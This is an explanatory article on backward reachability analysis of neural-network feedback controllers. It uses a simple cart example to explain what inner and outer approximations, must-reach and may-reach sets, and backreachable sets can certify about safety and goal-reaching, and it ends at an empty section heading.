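# Over-approximate and Under-approximate Backward Reachable Sets: What Each One Certifies

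## What is a backward reachable set, and why is it approximated?

A backward reachable set is the set of states from which a system will enter a chosen region, called the target set. For a vehicle, it might contain the positions and speeds from which the vehicle will hit an obstacle or reach a landing pad. For classical systems, a change of variables often lets an analyst switch between reasoning forward and backward in time. Researchers now train neural networks to steer walking robots and quadrotors, and these networks make the backward direction much harder because there is no simple way to solve a trained network for the inputs that lead to a given output.

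Most verification work uses forward reachability analysis, which starts from the states in which the system may begin and computes where it can go. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) describe a case where backward analysis does better. A robot drives towards an obstacle, and its controller steers it above or below depending on where it started. A method that describes the robot's future positions with a single convex shape (one without dents or holes) needs a shape that covers both routes, and so also the obstacle between them. The backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead into the obstacle, does not overlap with the starting region. The choice between forward and backward analysis also depends on whether the engineer knows the starting states or the target beforehand, as Everett, Habibi and colleagues point out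 in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021).

### The closed loop and its target

The systems in question move in discrete time steps. At each step the system is in a state x, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. A neural network π computes a control input from the state, u = π(x), and the dynamics (the system's laws of motion) determine the next state x' from x and u. Substituting the network into the dynamics gives a single function, the closed loop:

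x' = f(x)

Each control input changes the state, and the new state determines the next control input, so Everett and colleagues call the system a neural feedback loop. In the simplest version, there are no disturbances and the network is fixed, so every state has exactly one successor.

Write T for the target set. It can be a goal that the system ought to reach or an unsafe region that it ought to avoid, and the definition is the same for both. The one-step backward reachable set is

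B₁ = { x in D : f(x) in T },

the states that land in T at the next step. Mathematicians call this the preimage of T under f. Repeating the operation gives the t-step set,

B_t = { x in D : f(x) in B_{t−1} }, with B₀ = T,

which holds the states that land in T after exactly t steps.

D is the operating domain, a bounded region of states in which the engineer expects the system to remain. A target set alone does not limit where the system could have come from. Rober and colleagues give the example of a very fast vehicle, which could have reached the target from very far away, although the engineer may know that the vehicle never starts in a state from which it could go that fast. Restricting the analysis to D excludes such cases, but any conclusion then holds only for motion inside D.

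### An example with one neuron

Let the state x be the sideways offset of a cart from a painted line, anywhere in D = [−2, 2]. The controller is

u = −0.5·max(x, 0),

and the next state is x' = x + u. The function max(x, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the usual building block of the networks in this field: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The cart therefore halves a positive offset at each step and does nothing about a negative one. The target is T = [0.25, 0.75].

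We can find the exact one-step backward reachable set by treating the controller's two regimes separately. When x ≤ 0, the neuron is off, so u = 0 and x' = x. The next state is also zero or negative, so it lies outside T. When x > 0, u = −0.5x and x' = 0.5x. The next state lies in T when 0.25 ≤ 0.5x ≤ 0.75, that is, when 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. The exact set is therefore B₁ = [0.5, 1.5].

B₂ contains the states that land in [0.5, 1.5] after one step. The numbers from 1 to 3 are the ones that halve to a value in that interval, and the domain limits B₂ to [1, 2]. Because the definition requires a state to be in the target after exactly two steps, 0.6 belongs to B₁ but not to B₂. It moves to 0.3, inside the target, and then to 0.15, outside it.

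### Why the exact set is hard to compute

Two lines of algebra were enough for one neuron, but a real controller is harder. Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues both explain why running its network in reverse, from control inputs back through the layers to the states that produce them, fails. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input that is zero or negative, so an output of 0 does not determine the input. In the cart example, every state in [−2, 0] produces the control u = 0, and without the operating domain the entire negative half-line would. Sets carried backward through many such units quickly become unbounded.

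The weights can also make a layer impossible to invert, because each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix before applying the ReLU, and that matrix may have no inverse. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives the example of a layer with two inputs and one output, −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2. The inputs for which the output lies between 2 and 3 form an infinite band in the plane, because moving along the band doesn't change the output. Replacing the ReLU with a "leaky" version, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, makes the activation function invertible but not the weight matrix.

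These are obstacles to inverting the network, but the closed loop can be one-to-one even when the network inside it is not. In the cart example, no two states share a successor, although the controller gives the same output for half of the domain. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, were surprised to find that several trained networks were one-to-one, including a closed-loop model of an aircraft taxiing on a runway, and they used this property to speed up their computations. An engineer cannot assume that a given closed loop will have it.

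The example's method of doing one calculation per regime works for any ReLU network with linear dynamics. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), valid on one polyhedron, a flat-sided region of the state space. Within that region, a few linear inequalities describe the states that lead to a flat-sided target. The method can take a lot of computation because there can be many regions. A network with N neurons has 2^N conceivable on-off patterns, though far fewer occur in practice. Vincent and Schwager counted 166 regions in a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, which has 2²⁰ (over a million) conceivable patterns. But they report that the number of regions can reach 10⁵ to 10⁶ with only a few hundred neurons, and they know of no method that estimates it accurately without listing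 them.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts a 2014 result that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers when the hidden layers are wider than the input. More time steps also make the problem harder. Vincent and Schwager note that applying a network repeatedly is equivalent to applying one network made of copies joined end to end, so ten steps with a 100-neuron network involve as many on-off switches as one pass through a 1,000-neuron network.

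A cleverer method probably could not avoid the regions in general. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that deciding whether any allowed input leads a ReLU network into a given output set is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed input quickly, but no known algorithm settles the question in a reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Fully describing the preimage within the allowed inputs, in a form that shows whether it is empty, is at least as hard, because the description would also answer this question. The result concerns the worst case. In experiments with wide layers, Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the candidate pieces were empty.

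The nonempty pieces may be disconnected. With the controller u = 2·max(−x, 0), still a single neuron, the cart's loop sends every negative offset to its mirror image, so x' = |x|. The states that lead to [0.25, 0.75] are then that interval and [−0.75, −0.25]. Forets and Schilling found the same effect in a network they trained to imitate the parabola x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20. The inputs that give an output between 100 and 105, far outside the training data, form two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. A single interval covering both is about 152 long, and the true preimage fills less than 5% of it. With more state variables, the set can also be non-convex or have holes, like a ring, though Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, consider such irregular sets uncommon in practice.

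The exact backward reachable set can be computed for small loops with linear or piecewise-linear dynamics, although Rober and colleagues call the computation intractable for linear and nonlinear dynamics alike. Vincent and Schwager's exact method handled a taxiing model with about 100,000 regions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) gives a closed form for the exact one-step set under a ReLU controller. The set is a hybrid zonotope, which is described by a mix of continuous and on-off variables. Using the set can still be hard. To certify that the system avoids an unsafe region, Zhang, Zhang and Xu solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of those variables.

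Nonlinear dynamics make the backward reachable set harder to compute. If the laws of motion contain the sine of a steering angle, for example, the boundaries of the set are curved and the linear inequalities no longer describe it. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm yet computes the set directly. Approximating it also takes a lot of computation. Akinwande and colleagues tested their approximate methods on systems with at most six state variables, going back five steps. On the six-variable problem, a model of an aircraft's attitude, the two earlier tools they used for comparison ran out of time, so they had to switch those tools to a coarser setting.

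### Outer and inner sets

Most methods therefore give up the exact set and compute one that errs in a known direction. An over-approximation, or outer set, contains every state of the exact set and perhaps others. An under-approximation, or inner set, contains only states of the exact set and perhaps not all of them:

inner set ⊆ exact set ⊆ outer set

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, state this as two implications. If a state leads to the target, it is in the outer set, and if a state is in the inner set, it leads to the target. The converses need not hold. A method is sound when its developers have proved that the claimed inclusion always holds.

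The whole operating domain is a correct outer set for any target, and the empty set is a correct inner set, but neither is useful to an engineer. A useful approximation must also be close to the exact set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure closeness by volume and try to make the outer set as small and the inner set as large as they can. Approximation gives up precision for speed. On a tiny network with leaky ReLUs, Forets and Schilling computed an outer set about 100 times faster than the exact preimage, with a visibly coarser result.

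A common way to get both kinds of set is a relaxation, which replaces the network with a simple lower bound and a simple upper bound that enclose it over a stated region. For the cart, two straight lines over the whole domain [−2, 2] are enough. They give the outer set [0.5, 1.67], whose upper end is 5/3 rounded up, and the inner set [1, 1.5]. Five sample states show how the three intervals lie:

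| State x | Next state x' | In the target [0.25, 0.75]? | In the inner set [1, 1.5]? | In the exact set [0.5, 1.5]? | In the outer set [0.5, 1.67]? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | no | no | no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | no | no | no | no |

The cart reaches the target from 0.7, but the inner set leaves this state out. From 1.6 it overshoots to 0.8, but the outer set includes this state. The exact interval has length 1, the outer one about 1.17 and the inner one 0.5, so in this case the inner set loses more than the outer set adds. The outer set happens to start at exactly 0.5, and the inner set happens to end at exactly 1.5, because of the particular lines and target. Both errors occur because the space between the two lines includes control inputs that the network never produces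 at the state in question, and the calculation has to allow for all of them.

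## What does each kind of set prove, and what does it leave open?

Let P be the exact one-step backward reachable set of a target T, and let I and O be an inner and an outer set of P. A sound method guarantees only that I ⊆ P ⊆ O, so any conclusion about the system must follow from these two inclusions. For the cart, I = [1, 1.5], P = [0.5, 1.5] and O = [0.5, 1.67].

### Reading a single state

A state inside I is also in P, so it leads to the target. A state outside O is also outside P, so it does not lead to the target.

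Nothing follows from the other two positions, because outside I and inside O there are both states that reach T and states that miss it. States that lie in O but not in I are therefore undecided. An engineer can settle any one of them by running the network on it once, but a region contains infinitely many states, and no number of runs covers them all. (This assumes that each state has a single successor. With disturbances, the inner and outer sets have to approximate two different sets, the must-reach and the may-reach set.)

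The table applies the four positions to the cart, with T = [0.25, 0.75] first as a goal and then as an obstacle.

| T is | Position of x | Proposed conclusion | Valid? | Cart example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a goal | inside I | x reaches the goal | yes | 1.2 moves to 0.6, in T |
| a goal | outside O | x misses the goal | yes | 1.8 moves to 0.9, short of T |
| a goal | outside I | x misses the goal | no | 0.7 moves to 0.35, in T |
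| a goal | inside O | x reaches the goal | no | 1.6 moves to 0.8, short of T |
| an obstacle | inside I | x hits the obstacle | yes | 1.2 moves to 0.6, in T |
| an obstacle | outside O | x misses the obstacle | yes | 1.8 moves to 0.9, short of T |
| an obstacle | outside I | x misses the obstacle | no | 0.7 moves to 0.35, in T |
| an obstacle | inside O | x hits the obstacle | no | 1.6 moves to 0.8, short of T |

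The logic is the same for a goal and an obstacle, but the mistakes have different consequences. If T is an obstacle and an engineer treats 0.7 as safe because it lies outside I, the cart crashes. If she treats 1.6 as dangerous because it lies inside O, she only gives up a harmless starting point. If T is a goal, trusting 1.6 to reach it because it lies inside O leads to a failed mission, while rejecting 0.7 because it lies outside I only gives up a good starting point. This is why Rober and colleagues recommend outer sets for obstacles and inner sets for goals. Control theorists also use outer sets for unsafe targets in systems without networks. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) does so when an exact solution is infeasible, although its sets depend on the choice of control and not on a fixed controller.

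Each conclusion also applies to only one time step. A cart starting at 1.8 is at 0.9 after one step, still short of the obstacle, but hits it at 0.45 after two. So 1.8 is outside the one-step set but inside the two-step set [1, 2]. To call a starting point safe for ten steps, an engineer needs an outer set for each step, and the point must lie outside all ten sets and outside the obstacle itself.

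### Checking a whole set of starting states

Engineers usually want a claim about a set X₀ of possible starting states. Safety means that X₀ and P have no state in common, and reaching the goal means that P contains all of X₀. Engineers don't have P, so they use I or O in its place, whichever makes the test harder to pass. The same rule gives tests for the opposite claims, that some state in X₀ leads to the obstacle or that some state in X₀ misses the goal.

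| T is | Check | What it proves if it holds | Example X₀ | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an obstacle | X₀ and O are disjoint | every start misses T | [1.7, 1.9] | [0.85, 0.95] |
| a goal | I contains X₀ | every start reaches T | [1.1, 1.4] | [0.55, 0.7] |
| an obstacle | X₀ and I overlap | some start hits T | [1.4, 1.8] | [0.7, 0.9] |
| a goal | part of X₀ sticks out of O | some start misses T | [1.4, 1.8] | [0.7, 0.9] |

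The interval [1.4, 1.8] appears twice because it contains starting positions of both kinds. The position 1.4 is in I, and the cart moves from there to 0.7, which is inside T. The position 1.8 is outside O, and the cart moves from there to 0.9, which is short of T.

A failed check does not prove the opposite claim. For example, X₀ = [0.6, 0.9] lies inside O and does not touch I, so all four checks fail. Yet the cart reaches T from every state in this interval, because the next states are [0.3, 0.45]. All four checks also fail for X₀ = [1.55, 1.65], but there the cart misses T from every state, because the next states are [0.775, 0.825]. An engineer who has only I and O cannot tell these two cases apart, so she needs tighter sets or a different method.

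Claims about some starting point are easier to prove than claims about every starting point. A single simulated run that ends in the obstacle proves that the system is unsafe, without any set. An inner set adds a whole region of bad starting points, so the engineer can see where the problem is. Simulation cannot prove claims about every starting point. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry widely uses sampling because it scales well, but that it gives no formal guarantee.

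Rober and colleagues tested a robot that steers above or below an obstacle, and their safety check succeeded with one controller and failed with another. The obstacle is a square around the origin, extending 1 unit in each direction, and the robot starts in a smaller square centred 5 units to its left. With the first controller, the outer sets stay close to the obstacle and do not touch the starting square, so every start is safe. Computing these sets took 2.0 seconds. A forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but could not certify safety. They trained the second controller on altered data so that it drives towards the origin from some states. Its outer sets grew to cover the starting square, so the check failed.

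In that case the danger was real, because the researchers had put the fault there themselves. But a good controller with a loose relaxation can produce the same overlap, so an engineer who finds one still has to check whether any start leads to a collision. Rober and colleagues did this for a nonlinear version of the robot. Its outer sets extended to the right of the obstacle, where the controller should have been steering the robot away. The researchers simulated samples from the one-step outer set and found states from which the robot did drive into the obstacle. The controller's output included a heading between 0 and 2π, and both endpoints mean "to the right". The network gave headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because the network is continuous, it had to output π somewhere in between, and that heading points left, straight at the obstacle. The safety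 proof over nine steps still held, because the robot started on the left side and the outer sets never reached its starting region.

Akinwande and colleagues require the system to avoid the obstacle at every step, but it need only reach the goal at one. Their backward test for the goal passes only if the backward set at a single step t contains all of X₀. This is stricter than necessary when different starts arrive at different times. For the cart, take X₀ = [0.3, 1.9]. The exact backward sets for zero, one and two steps are [0.25, 0.75], [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 2]. None contains X₀, but together they cover it, so every start reaches the goal within two steps.

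### Why forward analysis needs one set and backward analysis two

Forward analysis computes R, the set of states that the system can be in after it starts in X₀. The system is safe if R and the obstacle are disjoint, and it succeeds if the goal contains R. Both conditions apply to every state in R, so an engineer can check them on an over-approximation R̄, which contains R. If R̄ lies in the goal, so does R, and if R̄ misses the obstacle, so does R. Everett and colleagues therefore verify both properties with one sequence of over-approximations.

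The relaxation of the cart's controller shows this in numbers. Its two straight lines guarantee that, for every x in [−2, 2],

0.75x − 0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x.

From [1.1, 1.4], the next state must lie in [0.325, 0.7]. This interval is wider than the exact one, [0.55, 0.7], but it is still inside T, so the cart reaches the goal. From [1.7, 1.9], the next state must lie in [0.775, 0.95], which does not touch T, so the cart avoids the obstacle. Both results use the same bounds and the same kind of approximation.

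In backward analysis, the engineer proves claims about the starts in X₀ by comparing them with P. To prove that the cart reaches a goal, she has to show that every start is in P. An over-approximation can't prove this because it may include states that don't reach the goal. For example, O contains all of [1.55, 1.65], and the cart stops short of the goal from every state in that interval. To prove safety, she has to show that every start is outside P. An under-approximation can't prove this because it may leave out dangerous states. For example, I contains no state in [0.6, 0.9], but the cart hits the obstacle from every state in that interval. Proving that the cart reaches the goal therefore requires a set contained in P, while proving safety requires a set that contains P, so only an exact set works for both.

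*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) explains that a forward inner approximation proves a safety property false if it contains a state that violates the property. A forward over-approximation that touches the obstacle does not prove a collision, because the system may never reach the part that touches. An engineer who wants to establish all four claims therefore needs both kinds of set, whether the analysis runs forward or backward. Forward analysis has the advantage for safety and reaching the goal, the two claims that matter most in certification.

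Akinwande and colleagues measured how much this advantage helps. Their strategy runs a forward analysis from X₀ for most of the time horizon and a backward analysis from the target for the last few steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, they check that the forward outer set lies inside the backward inner set. The system is then certain to reach the goal from every state it can be in at that moment. To prove safety, they check that the forward sets do not overlap the obstacle at any step and that the last forward set does not overlap the backward outer sets.

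On a car model with the smallest controller, forward analysis alone took 1,303 seconds and settled both properties. The combined strategy took 281 seconds for the goal and 292 for the obstacle, or 573 in total. It was more than four times faster for each property but only 2.3 times faster for both, because the backward part has to run twice. On a six-variable aircraft model, forward analysis took 6,980 seconds, while the combined strategy took 8,365 for the goal and 4,001 for the obstacle, so it would still have saved time for an engineer who needed only the safety proof.

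### Combining and reshaping sets

Algorithms usually simplify the shapes of the sets they compute, merge pieces or reuse old results, and each operation must preserve the inclusion that the set's guarantee depends on.

Any set that contains an outer set is also an outer set, so an engineer may enlarge O, put a box around it or replace it with its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it). The intersection of two outer sets is also an outer set, because P lies inside both, and it is at least as tight as either one. Akinwande and colleagues use this repeatedly, computing an outer set over the operating domain, then treating the result as a new, smaller domain and computing again. The relaxation is tighter over a smaller region, and on the aircraft model the repetition shrank the outer set's volume by a factor of about 200. For the cart, one repetition is enough. Every state in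 [0.5, 1.67] is positive, so the neuron is always on there, the relaxation has no error, and the new outer set is exactly [0.5, 1.5].

Intersecting outer sets is only correct when each set covers all of P. Some algorithms split the domain into pieces and compute an outer set for the part of P in each piece, so these partial sets have to be united. If the cart's domain is split at 1.2, the partial outer sets are [0.5, 1.2] and [1.2, 1.67], and their intersection is just the point 1.2. Rober and colleagues unite the partial sets and then put a box around the union, which loses some precision but keeps the guarantee.

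Any part of an inner set is also an inner set, so an engineer may shrink I, for example to a box that fits inside it. A union of inner sets is also an inner set, since every state in it comes from a set whose states all reach the target. But a box around inner sets, or their convex hull, may include states that do not reach the target. In the loop x' = |x|, both [−0.75, −0.25] and [0.25, 0.75] are inner sets, and even exact pieces of P. Their convex hull, [−0.75, 0.75], contains 0, where the system stays and never reaches T. The hull would be an inner set if P were convex, but an engineer seldom knows that in advance. Akinwande and colleagues choose a box within the convex hull of sampled states that reach the target, but they treat it only as a candidate and confirm it with a separate forward computation.

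An inner set is still valid if a piece is missing, but an outer set may then fail to contain all of P, in which case it proves nothing. The algorithm in *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both kinds of set for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs. It splits the input region into pieces and bounds the network's output on each one. It discards a piece if the bounds prove that no input in it reaches the target, and accepts the whole piece if they prove that every input does. From an undecided piece it takes an inner part and an outer part. If it runs out of time, it adds every unprocessed piece to the outer set and none to the inner set, so both sets remain valid. Albool and Shoukry tested both inclusions on small networks with two inputs, where they could map the true set on a fine grid, and found no violations in 859 trials.

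Taking complements in D turns one kind of set into the other. The states of D outside P are exactly the states that miss T. Since O contains P, every state of D outside O misses T, so D without O is an inner set for missing T. Similarly, D without I is an outer set for missing T. An engineer can therefore get an inner set for T from a tool that computes only outer sets, by computing an outer set of the states that miss T and removing it from D. *Convex Computation of the Reachable Set for Hybrid Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2016) uses this method for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

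Under the relaxation, the cart may miss T whenever 0.75x − 0.5 is below 0.25 or 0.5x is above 0.75, which means x is below 1 or above 1.5. The remaining states, [1, 1.5], are the inner set from before. The states that may miss T lie on both sides of this interval, so a tool that returns a single box would return all of [−2, 2]. That is a valid outer set, but it leaves the inner set empty.

The swap also means that whether safety requires an outer or an inner set depends on the engineer's choice of target. She needs an outer set if the target is the obstacle, but an inner set if it is the safe region, because staying safe then means reaching the target.

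### What a volume proves

Because I ⊆ P ⊆ O, the volume of P lies between the volumes of I and O. Dividing each volume by the volume of the domain D gives the share of states in that set. The cart's domain has length 4, so the inner set covers 12.5% of it, the exact set 25% and the outer set 29.2%. An engineer who knows only I and O can say that at least 12.5% of the states in D lead to the target and at least 70.8% do not. The remaining 16.7% are undecided.

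If the cart is equally likely to start anywhere in D, these shares also bound the probability that it lands in T at the next step, which is between 12.5% and 29.2%. For any other distribution of starting positions, the engineer has to measure I and O again with that distribution. Suppose the cart starts between 0.5 and 1, with every position equally likely. It then always lands in T, but I contains only the end point of that interval and O contains all of it, so the bounds are 0% and 100%, which are correct but uninformative. A small outer set also does not prove that a system is safe, because the system may start inside it.

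If an inner set consists of several overlapping pieces, the sum of their volumes counts some states more than once and can exceed the volume of P, so it isn't a valid lower bound. Overlap between outer pieces only makes the upper bound looser. Comparing inner and outer volumes to judge tightness also requires that both sets be computed for the same target. Akinwande and colleagues report volumes for both kinds of set on each of their test systems, but they compute the outer sets for the region to be avoided and the inner sets for the goal, so the difference between the two volumes doesn't measure how tight either approximation is.

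Computing a volume exactly is often impractical in higher dimensions, so researchers, including Albool and Shoukry, estimate it from random samples. The inclusions are still proven, but the percentages are statistical estimates. For example, with 4,000 samples, an estimated share of about one half has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Albool and Shoukry also computed such shares for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They took five runs in which the robot fell and, for each one, looked at a box of states around the robot's recorded state up to 20 steps before the fall. For each box they report the share of states that surely lead to a fall and the share that surely do not. The true share of falling states is at least the first figure and at most one minus the second. These guarantees apply to a linearised model, which replaces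 the robot's dynamics with straight-line approximations along the recorded run. The simulator can behave differently, for example when a foot touches the ground, so as a separate check they ran it from sampled states certified to fall.

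## What changes when there are disturbances or the control is not fixed?

The conclusions so far assume that each state has exactly one successor, so a state either leads to the target or does not. With wind, a slippery floor or a sensor error, the same state can reach the target on one run and miss it on the next. The assumption also fails when an engineer has not settled on a controller and wants to know what any controller could achieve. In either case, "the states that reach the target" can mean several sets, and the engineer has to pick one before choosing between an inner and an outer approximation.

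### Must-reach and may-reach sets

Akinwande and colleagues model a disturbance as an unknown term ε that enters the dynamics at each step. The engineer knows only the set E of values that ε may take. A state x then has a whole set of possible successors,

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ : ε in E },

where F holds the system's own laws of motion, u(x) is the network's output and δ is the length of a time step. They define two backward sets for a target T:

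must-reach set = { x : next(x) ⊆ T }

may-reach set = { x : next(x) ∩ T ≠ ∅ }

The system enters T under every admissible disturbance if it starts in the must-reach set, and under at least one if it starts in the may-reach set.

Suppose something pushes the cart sideways by an unknown amount w between −0.1 and 0.1, so that x' = x + u + w. From a positive offset x, the next state can be anywhere in [0.5x − 0.1, 0.5x + 0.1]. All of this interval lies in T = [0.25, 0.75] when 0.5x − 0.1 ≥ 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.1 ≤ 0.75, so the must-reach set is [0.7, 1.3]. Some of it lies in T when 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.25 and 0.5x − 0.1 ≤ 0.75, so the may-reach set is [0.3, 1.7]. From a zero or negative offset, the cart gets to 0.1 at most, so it cannot reach T.

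Without the push, both sets are [0.5, 1.5]. Each end moves by twice the largest possible push because the controller halves the offset. If the push could be as large as 0.25, the cart would be certain to reach T only from x = 1. If it could be any larger, the must-reach set would be empty, even though the network is the same. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on the push being correct. If the true push can be 0.15, the cart can move from 0.7 to 0.2 and miss T.

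The states in [0.3, 0.7) and (1.3, 1.7] belong to the may-reach set but not to the must-reach set. In the undisturbed example, each state between I and O had a definite outcome, and one run of the network revealed it. Here the outcome depends on the push, so a tighter analysis cannot determine it. A run from 0.4 that ends in T shows that 0.4 is in the may-reach set, and a run from 0.4 that misses T shows that it is not in the must-reach set. But no number of successful runs from 0.9 proves that 0.9 is in the must-reach set, because the next push could be one that has not yet occurred.

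The must-reach set covers 15% of the domain and the may-reach set covers 35%. If the cart is equally likely to start anywhere in D, the probability that it is in T after one step is therefore between 15% and 35%, no matter how the pushes are distributed within their limits.

A relaxation affects the calculation in the same way as a disturbance, because it also replaces one successor with a range. Rober and colleagues, whose systems have no disturbances, define their outer set as the states from which some successor under the relaxed system lies in T, and their inner set as the states from which every such successor does. The cart's O = [0.5, 1.67] and I = [1, 1.5] are thus the may-reach and must-reach sets of the relaxed loop. With the push as well, the next state lies between 0.75x − 0.6 and 0.5x + 0.1, so the outer approximation of the may-reach set is [0.3, 1.8] and the inner approximation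 of the must-reach set is [1.14, 1.3], rounded inwards. A tighter relaxation can bring these intervals closer to the exact sets, [0.3, 1.7] and [0.7, 1.3], but the difference between the exact sets will remain because it comes from the push.

### Choosing the set before the approximation

The engineer still needs an over-approximation for an obstacle and an under-approximation for a goal, but now they approximate two different sets. For the obstacle, she over-approximates the may-reach set, because no admissible push can be allowed to take the cart there. For the goal, she under-approximates the must-reach set, because every admissible push has to take the cart there. Akinwande and colleagues call the first approximation an "outer set" and the second an "inner set".

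Both choices have to be right. Suppose T is an obstacle and a tool returns [0.6, 1.4]. This interval contains the must-reach set [0.7, 1.3], so it is a correct over-approximation of that set, and over-approximations are the right kind for obstacles. But the cart can start at 0.4, outside the interval, and a push of 0.1 takes it to 0.3, inside the obstacle.

Now suppose T is a goal and the tool returns [0.4, 1.6]. This interval correctly under-approximates the may-reach set [0.3, 1.7], and an under-approximation is the right kind of approximation for a goal. But from 0.4 the cart lands somewhere in [0.1, 0.3], and with no push it stops at 0.2, short of the goal.

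From every state outside [0.6, 1.4], some push makes the cart miss T, so the engineer can rule these states out as starts for a mission that has to succeed. From every state inside [0.4, 1.6], some push takes the cart into T, so these states are unsafe starts if T is an obstacle.

Taking complements swaps may-reach sets with must-reach sets, as well as outer approximations with inner ones. If a state is not in the may-reach set of T, all its successors lie outside T, so it is in the must-reach set of the region outside T. To certify a goal with a tool that computes only outer approximations, the engineer therefore has to remove from D all the states that *may* miss T, not just those that must miss it. For the cart, the exact states that may miss T are [−2, 0.7) and (1.3, 2], and removing them leaves the must-reach set [0.7, 1.3].

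### When the controller is free

The network may also be unknown. Rober and colleagues define the backreachable set as the states from which at least one admissible control input leads into the target, whether or not the network would choose that input. Suppose the cart has no disturbance and its motor can apply any input in [−1, 0], the range the network uses on D. From x, the cart can then move to any point in [x − 1, x]. This interval intersects T when x ≥ 0.25 and x − 1 ≤ 0.75, so the backreachable set is [0.25, 1.75].

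The network's own backward reachable set [0.5, 1.5] lies inside the backreachable set because the network's input is one of the admissible ones. The same is true of any controller that respects the input limits, so the backreachable set is an outer set for all of them. From 1.9, the cart ends up between 0.9 and 1.9 whatever the controller does, so it cannot hit an obstacle at T. This proof remains valid if the engineer retrains the network, but it fails if she has the limits wrong. If she had assumed that inputs lie in [−0.5, 0], she would have computed [0.25, 1.25] and declared 1.4 safe, although the network applies −0.7 there and moves the cart to 0.7, inside T.

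Rober and colleagues call the backreachable set a very conservative over-approximation of the network's set. They use it mainly to get a region, smaller than the operating domain, over which to relax the network or the dynamics. For the cart, the relaxation has no error over [0.25, 1.75], which contains only positive states. The benefit depends on tight limits, but Akinwande and colleagues point out that tight bounds on a controller's outputs are often hard to obtain and that loose ones leave the resulting sets large.

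A state's membership in the backreachable set does not guarantee that a particular network will reach the goal from that state. The state 0.3 is in the set because the input 0 keeps the cart at 0.3, inside the goal T. The network applies −0.15 instead and moves the cart out of T.

Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls a backward reachable set maximal if it contains the states from which *some* input leads into the target, and minimal if it contains those from which *every* input does. For one step without disturbances, the maximal set is the backreachable set. A state x is in the cart's minimal set if the whole interval [x − 1, x] lies in T. That interval has length 1 and T has length 0.5, so the minimal set is empty. If the motor could only apply inputs in [−0.3, 0], the minimal set would be [0.55, 0.75], and the cart would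 enter T from there under any controller within those limits.

If T is an obstacle, a state outside the minimal set has at least one input that avoids T, but a particular controller may not choose that input. In the example the minimal set is empty, so the cart can avoid T from every state in D. From x = 1, for instance, the input 0 leaves the cart at 1 and the input −1 takes it to 0. But the network applies −0.5, which moves the cart to 0.5. Under this network the cart enters T from every state in [0.5, 1.5], a quarter of the domain, so the empty minimal set does not prove that the network is safe.

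Mitchell proves that the system is safe over a time horizon under every possible input exactly when no maximal set, at any time up to the horizon, contains a starting state. To show that a safe input exists, he needs the minimal reach tube, which holds the states from which every input leads into the target at *some* time up to the horizon. Every starting state has a safe input exactly when none of them lies in this tube, and the input may differ between starting states.

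One of his examples shows why different starting states may need different inputs. A vehicle moves right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at any speed up to 1. It starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2 and a height between −2 and 2. The obstacle spans positions 5 to 7 and heights −2 to 2. The minimal tube consists of the obstacle and a triangle in front of it, with its tip at position 3 and height 0. The starting region lies outside this tube, so the vehicle can always avoid the obstacle by going up from the upper half of the region and down from the lower half. A controller that always went up would fail, because from position 2 and height −2 the vehicle would reach position 5 at height 1 and hit the obstacle. If the obstacle instead spans heights −4 to 4, the tip of the triangle moves to position 1, and no input avoids a collision from position 2 and height 0.

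Forward analysis, which has the advantage when the controller is fixed, does not work here. The forward counterpart of the minimal tube contains the states that, for every input, the vehicle reaches from some start. With the tall obstacle and the same starting region, its tip is at position 4, short of the obstacle, although the situation is unsafe. With starting heights from −4 to 4 and the small obstacle, the tip is at position 6, inside the obstacle, although every start has a safe input. Mitchell concludes that the forward minimal sets give no information about whether a safe input exists. Their definition fixes the input before the starting state, whereas a controller observes the state before choosing the input.

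The minimal set for one exact moment is not enough either. Mitchell takes a point that moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, with the target [−1, 0]. From x = 2, the point passes through the target at every speed. It is inside between times 0.67 and 1 at speed 3, and between times 2 and 3 at speed 1, so these intervals do not overlap. The state 2 is therefore in none of the minimal sets, which together cover only [−1, 0.5]. It is in the minimal tube, however, which grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Checking only the separate sets would wrongly suggest that the point can avoid the target.

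### Control against disturbance

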